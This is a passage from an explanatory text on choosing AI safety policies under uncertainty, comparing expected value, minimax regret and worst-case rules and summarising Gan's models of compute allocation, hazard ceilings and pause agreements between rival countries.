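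| Description of where waiting fails | Coverage | Density |
|---|---|---|
| *c* above 3 and *a* above 3 | 58% | 99% |
| *a* above 3 | 85% | 81% |
| *a* above 2 | almost 100% | 60% |
| *c* × *a* above 9.8 | 100% | 100% |

No single box does well on both measures, because the true boundary is a curve and a box has straight sides. The analyst could use several boxes, but the description would be longer. Adding the product *c* × *a* to the search as a variable works better here, because it gives a perfect description with one condition. But she has to suspect that the product matters, which may not be obvious in a model with a dozen drivers.

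The 48 percent is not a probability, just as a count of cells in a grid is not. If she spread the same growth factors evenly on a linear scale, the figure would be 67 percent, and the densities would change too.

### Regret and the extreme cells

Counting failures gives a narrow miss the same weight as a disaster. Regret measures how much worse a policy does in a given scenario than the best policy for that scenario. In each cell of the example, the better of the two policies has zero regret, and the table gives the regret of the other.

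| Growth of training compute per year | *a* = 1.5 | *a* = 3 | *a* = 6 |
|---|---|---|---|
| *c* = 2 | Acting: 4.3 | Acting: 2.8 | Waiting: 2.0 |
| *c* = 3 | Acting: 3.7 | Acting: 0.7 | Waiting: 8.1 |
| *c* = 5 | Acting: 1.8 | Waiting: 4.9 | Waiting: 21.1 |

Under the minimax regret rule, the best policy is the one whose largest regret is smallest. Acting at once has a largest regret of about 4, in the slowest cell, while waiting has a largest regret of about 21, in the fastest cell, so acting at once is better than waiting. The revised policy is better than both, with a largest regret of 2.6. It would no longer beat acting at once if a year's delay reduced the precaution's cut to less than about 42 percent.

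The rule needs no probabilities, but it does need a list of scenarios, and the extreme ones determine the result. When the only options are acting and waiting, it favours acting exactly when the highest and lowest risks on the list add up to more than 20 percent. An analyst would make the same choice by giving the scenarios with those two risks a 50 percent chance each and the other seven none, weights that few people would openly defend.

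In this example, the rule still favours acting when the two fastest cells are removed. The largest regret of waiting is 8.1 without the fastest cell and 4.9 without both, which is still slightly above the 4.3 for acting. If the cell with *c* = 5 and *a* = 3 is also removed, the largest regret of waiting falls to 2.0 and the rule favours waiting. An analyst who believed that there isn't enough money for compute to grow 5× a year for four years, and that algorithms can't improve 6× a year, would be left with four cells, and the precaution wouldn't be worthwhile in any of them.

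However slow the growth in a new cell, the regret of acting can never exceed 5, the cost of the precaution, but a new column for *a* = 10 would raise the largest regret of waiting from 21 to 37. When a precaution's cost is small compared with the harm, taking it is therefore the better choice under minimax regret as soon as the list includes one sufficiently dangerous scenario. People who disagree about the precaution then have to argue about whether that scenario belongs on the list.

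### Ceilings and deadlines

Gan's papers are the most developed attempt to compare AI policies numerically without agreed probabilities. They use the takeoff model described earlier, with the productivity of safety research as the unknown. For the baseline, Gan fitted this productivity to the AI Futures Project's judgements.

Gan asks whether a regulator can promise both a ceiling on the hazard rate and a limit on delay. The ceiling is 0.0492 a month, which means about a 4.8 percent chance of catastrophe in a month spent at the ceiling. The limit on delay is that no level of capability may arrive more than 12 months later than it would at full speed. Both promises have to hold for every productivity that the regulator can't rule out.

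Without any safety knowledge, the danger of merely having the final model in use would be about 57 times the ceiling, so safety research has to halve it about 5.8 times. At the baseline productivity, with all compute devoted to safety, each halving takes 2.9 months, so all of them take 17.2 months. The takeoff period can last at most 30 months, 18 at full speed plus the 12 that the deadline allows. If safety research productivity is below 17.2/30, or 0.57, of the baseline, no policy can keep both promises.

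The calculation behind this minimum leaves no compute for developing the model, so meeting it isn't enough. Gan proposes putting all compute into safety research for a year, then following the original development path a year late. Compute quadruples in that year, so capability research needs only an eighth of the available compute instead of half, and safety research gets the rest. This policy keeps both promises if productivity is at least 0.69 of the baseline. Between 0.57 and 0.69, Gan's results neither provide a policy that works nor rule one out.

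At the baseline productivity, the learn-first policy leaves a 2 percent probability of catastrophe, compared with 75 percent at full speed. At the 0.69 bound, the policy leaves 8 percent. Customers get no service for 30 months under this policy and lose 13 percent of the value of five years of service. If the regulator could rule out any productivity below the baseline, customers could lose only 4.1 percent of that value under a different version of the policy, which would leave an 8 percent risk. Better evidence about safety research would therefore be worth a lot to them. The ceiling alone would not keep the risk this low, because a company that stayed exactly at the ceiling for all 30 months would have a 77 percent chance of catastrophe.

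These results keep the takeoff model's assumptions about compute growth and the end of the danger. They also assume that companies comply, that assessors can measure the hazard, and that a fixed deadline can represent a rival's behaviour. Perhaps the most important assumption is that safety knowledge gained on early models fully protects later ones. If half of that knowledge lost its value as capability rose, the learn-first policy would need safety research to be more productive than in the baseline.

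Gan also tests simpler rules in ten versions of the safety technology, adjusting each version so that development at full speed still carries a 75 percent risk. The versions differ, for example, in whether stronger models make safety research more productive. The table gives the range of effects on the probability of catastrophe.

| Rule | Least favourable version | Most favourable version |
|---|---|---|
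| 12-month pause in capability research, with the freed compute going to safety | 21 points lower | 68 points lower |
| Minimum shares of compute for customers and safety research | 15 points lower | 71 points lower |
| Capability researchers may use only older AI models | 12 points higher | 36 points lower |
| Ceiling on the hazard rate, met by slowing down | 24 points higher | 74 points lower |

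The ceiling has both the best and the worst result in the table. It slows development late in the takeoff period, when keeping the current model in use is already dangerous, and in some versions the extra safety research doesn't make up for the extra exposure. The ceiling is the best choice if an analyst considers only the most favourable version, but the pause and the minimum shares reduce risk in every version.

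Gan (2026) applies minimax regret in *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute*. A regulator must choose one division of compute before learning which of 13 safety technologies is the real one, while respecting limits on delay and on lost customer services. Regret is the extra probability of catastrophe compared with the best choice for someone who knew the technology. In ten of the 13, regret is at most 0.28 percentage points. In the other three, safety research also speeds up capability research, and the largest regret is 5.9 points in the main case.

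The regulator would gain more from learning whether safety research has this side effect than from learning whether it is productive. In the main case, knowing whether the side effect exists would reduce the largest regret to zero, while knowing whether productivity is weak would leave it at 5.9 points. However, a rule can have low regret and still leave a high risk. If danger continues after the takeoff period, the chosen rule leaves a 99 percent probability of catastrophe, and its regret is low because every other available rule leaves nearly the same probability.

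### Agreements between rival countries

The deadline exists because a rival might overtake a country that slows down. Gan models this with a leading country and a follower six months behind that agree to pause capability research. If the follower cheated from the first day, it would need 12 months to reach the leader's frozen level. If it started cheating after 12 months, it would need 8.6 months, and after 24 months, 5.74. The time shrinks because both countries' compute keeps doubling every six months during the pause, so a secret programme would advance faster across the same capability gap.

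As the time to respond shrinks, inspectors have to find cheating faster, which costs more. With Gan's figures, the monitoring needed to deter cheating costs more than the agreement is worth to the two countries once the response time falls below 6.89 months, which happens 18.9 months into the pause. The table gives the last month in which both countries would still gain from the agreement if one assumption changed.

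| Change to the baseline | Last month |
|---|---|
| None | 18.9 |
| Monitoring costs half as much | 31.8 |
| Monitoring costs twice as much | Never worthwhile |
| Compute doubles every three months | 10.9 |
| Both countries do equal, verified safety research | 25.5 |
| The follower's time to respond to cheating by the leader also shrinks | 12.4 |

The date depends heavily on assumptions that have no data behind them. Gan chose the cost of monitoring and the value that each country places on survival and strategic control. The baseline also holds the follower's time to respond at 12 months and assumes that the follower initially gets 81 percent of its progress by absorbing the leader's advances, a share that Gan inferred from the AI Futures Project's guess about catch-up time. It treats overtaking the frozen leader as a decisive gain, even though a leader in the simulation that waited out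 the full 36-month pause before restarting would still finish the takeoff period first. The finding that the response time shrinks is more robust, because it follows from growing compute and appears in every variant that starts with some time to respond.

Adding a rival to the model can also change whether a domestic policy reduces risk. In Gan's simulations, a monthly ceiling lowers the probability of catastrophe from the leader's own AI from 75 to 65 percent. If the follower keeps racing, the same ceiling raises the global probability from 80 to 97 percent, because the leader slows down just when capabilities are most dangerous and the follower catches up. Minimum shares of compute for customers and safety lower the global probability to 41 percent, assuming that all danger ends when either country finishes. If the follower's danger continues until it finishes too, the probability is 86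 percent.

None of these papers varies compute growth and algorithmic progress together in a grid. Gan varies safety productivity widely but changes compute growth only in separate checks. A full robust analysis would vary compute growth and algorithmic progress together and might find that the ranking of the policies depends on the combination of the two.

### Three ways to choose

When the best policy differs between scenarios, the planner needs a rule for choosing a policy. One way to compare rules is to work out the most she could pay for the precaution in the example under each rule.

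| Rule | Highest acceptable cost |
|---|---|
| Use only the central cell | 4.3 |
| Expected value, three priors | 5.2, 6.3 and 7.4 |
| Expected value, nine cells weighted equally | 7.5 |
| Minimax regret | 13.4 |
| Worst case | 26.1 |

A prior is a probability distribution held before seeing further evidence. The three priors here come from the earlier simulations in which the two drivers have a correlation of −0.6, 0 or 0.6. The planner has to choose between the rules at a cost of 10 but not at a cost of 5, where every rule except the one that uses only the central cell supports the precaution.

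The worst-case rule compares policies only by what each would cost in its worst scenario, which here is the fastest cell for both. The rule justifies paying 26 for the precaution, even though the precaution would be worth that much in only one of the nine cells. Critics object that this lets the least plausible scenario override all the others. Defenders reply that averages are a poor guide to an irreversible catastrophe, because society would have no later chance to make up the loss. That argument has some force for human extinction, but much less for a costly cyberattack. The argument also provides no way to decide which scenarios are plausible enough to include, and adding a faster one would raise the amount the rule justifies paying.

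Minimax regret accounts for the cost of unnecessary precautions, but its ranking of two policies can depend on a third that nobody chooses. If the precaution costs 14, the largest regret is 13.3 for acting and 12.1 for waiting, so the rule selects waiting. Now suppose the planner could also ban further development, which costs 25 and removes all the risk. The ban is the best policy in the fastest cell, so the largest regret rises to 15.1 for acting and 27.1 for waiting. The ban's own largest regret is 23.7, in the slowest cell, so the rule now selects acting. The usual reply is that regret should depend on what was possible, and that a planner who could have imposed a ban did give up more by waiting. This is reasonable if the ban was a real option, but it means that anyone who controls the list of options can influence the result.

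Comparing expected values under several priors avoids both problems, since the calculation under each prior includes every scenario and a rejected option can't change how the others rank. The main objection is that the policies may rank differently under different priors. At a cost of 6, the precaution comes out ahead under two of the three priors but not the third, and the method gives no way to choose between these results. Averaging the priors would produce a single prior, which the analyst wanted to avoid. The method's defenders reply that agreement among very different priors is strong support for a policy, and that disagreement shows what to investigate. In this case, the planner would learn that her decision depends on how compute growth and algorithmic progress are correlated.

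It is probably best to start with each policy's expected value under several priors, which shows how much probability someone would have to put on fast growth to favour each policy. If different priors favour different policies, a table of regrets can show which mistake would be worse. Worst-case rules make most sense as limits on a few irreversible harms, such as a ceiling on the hazard rate, rather than as a way to rank every policy.
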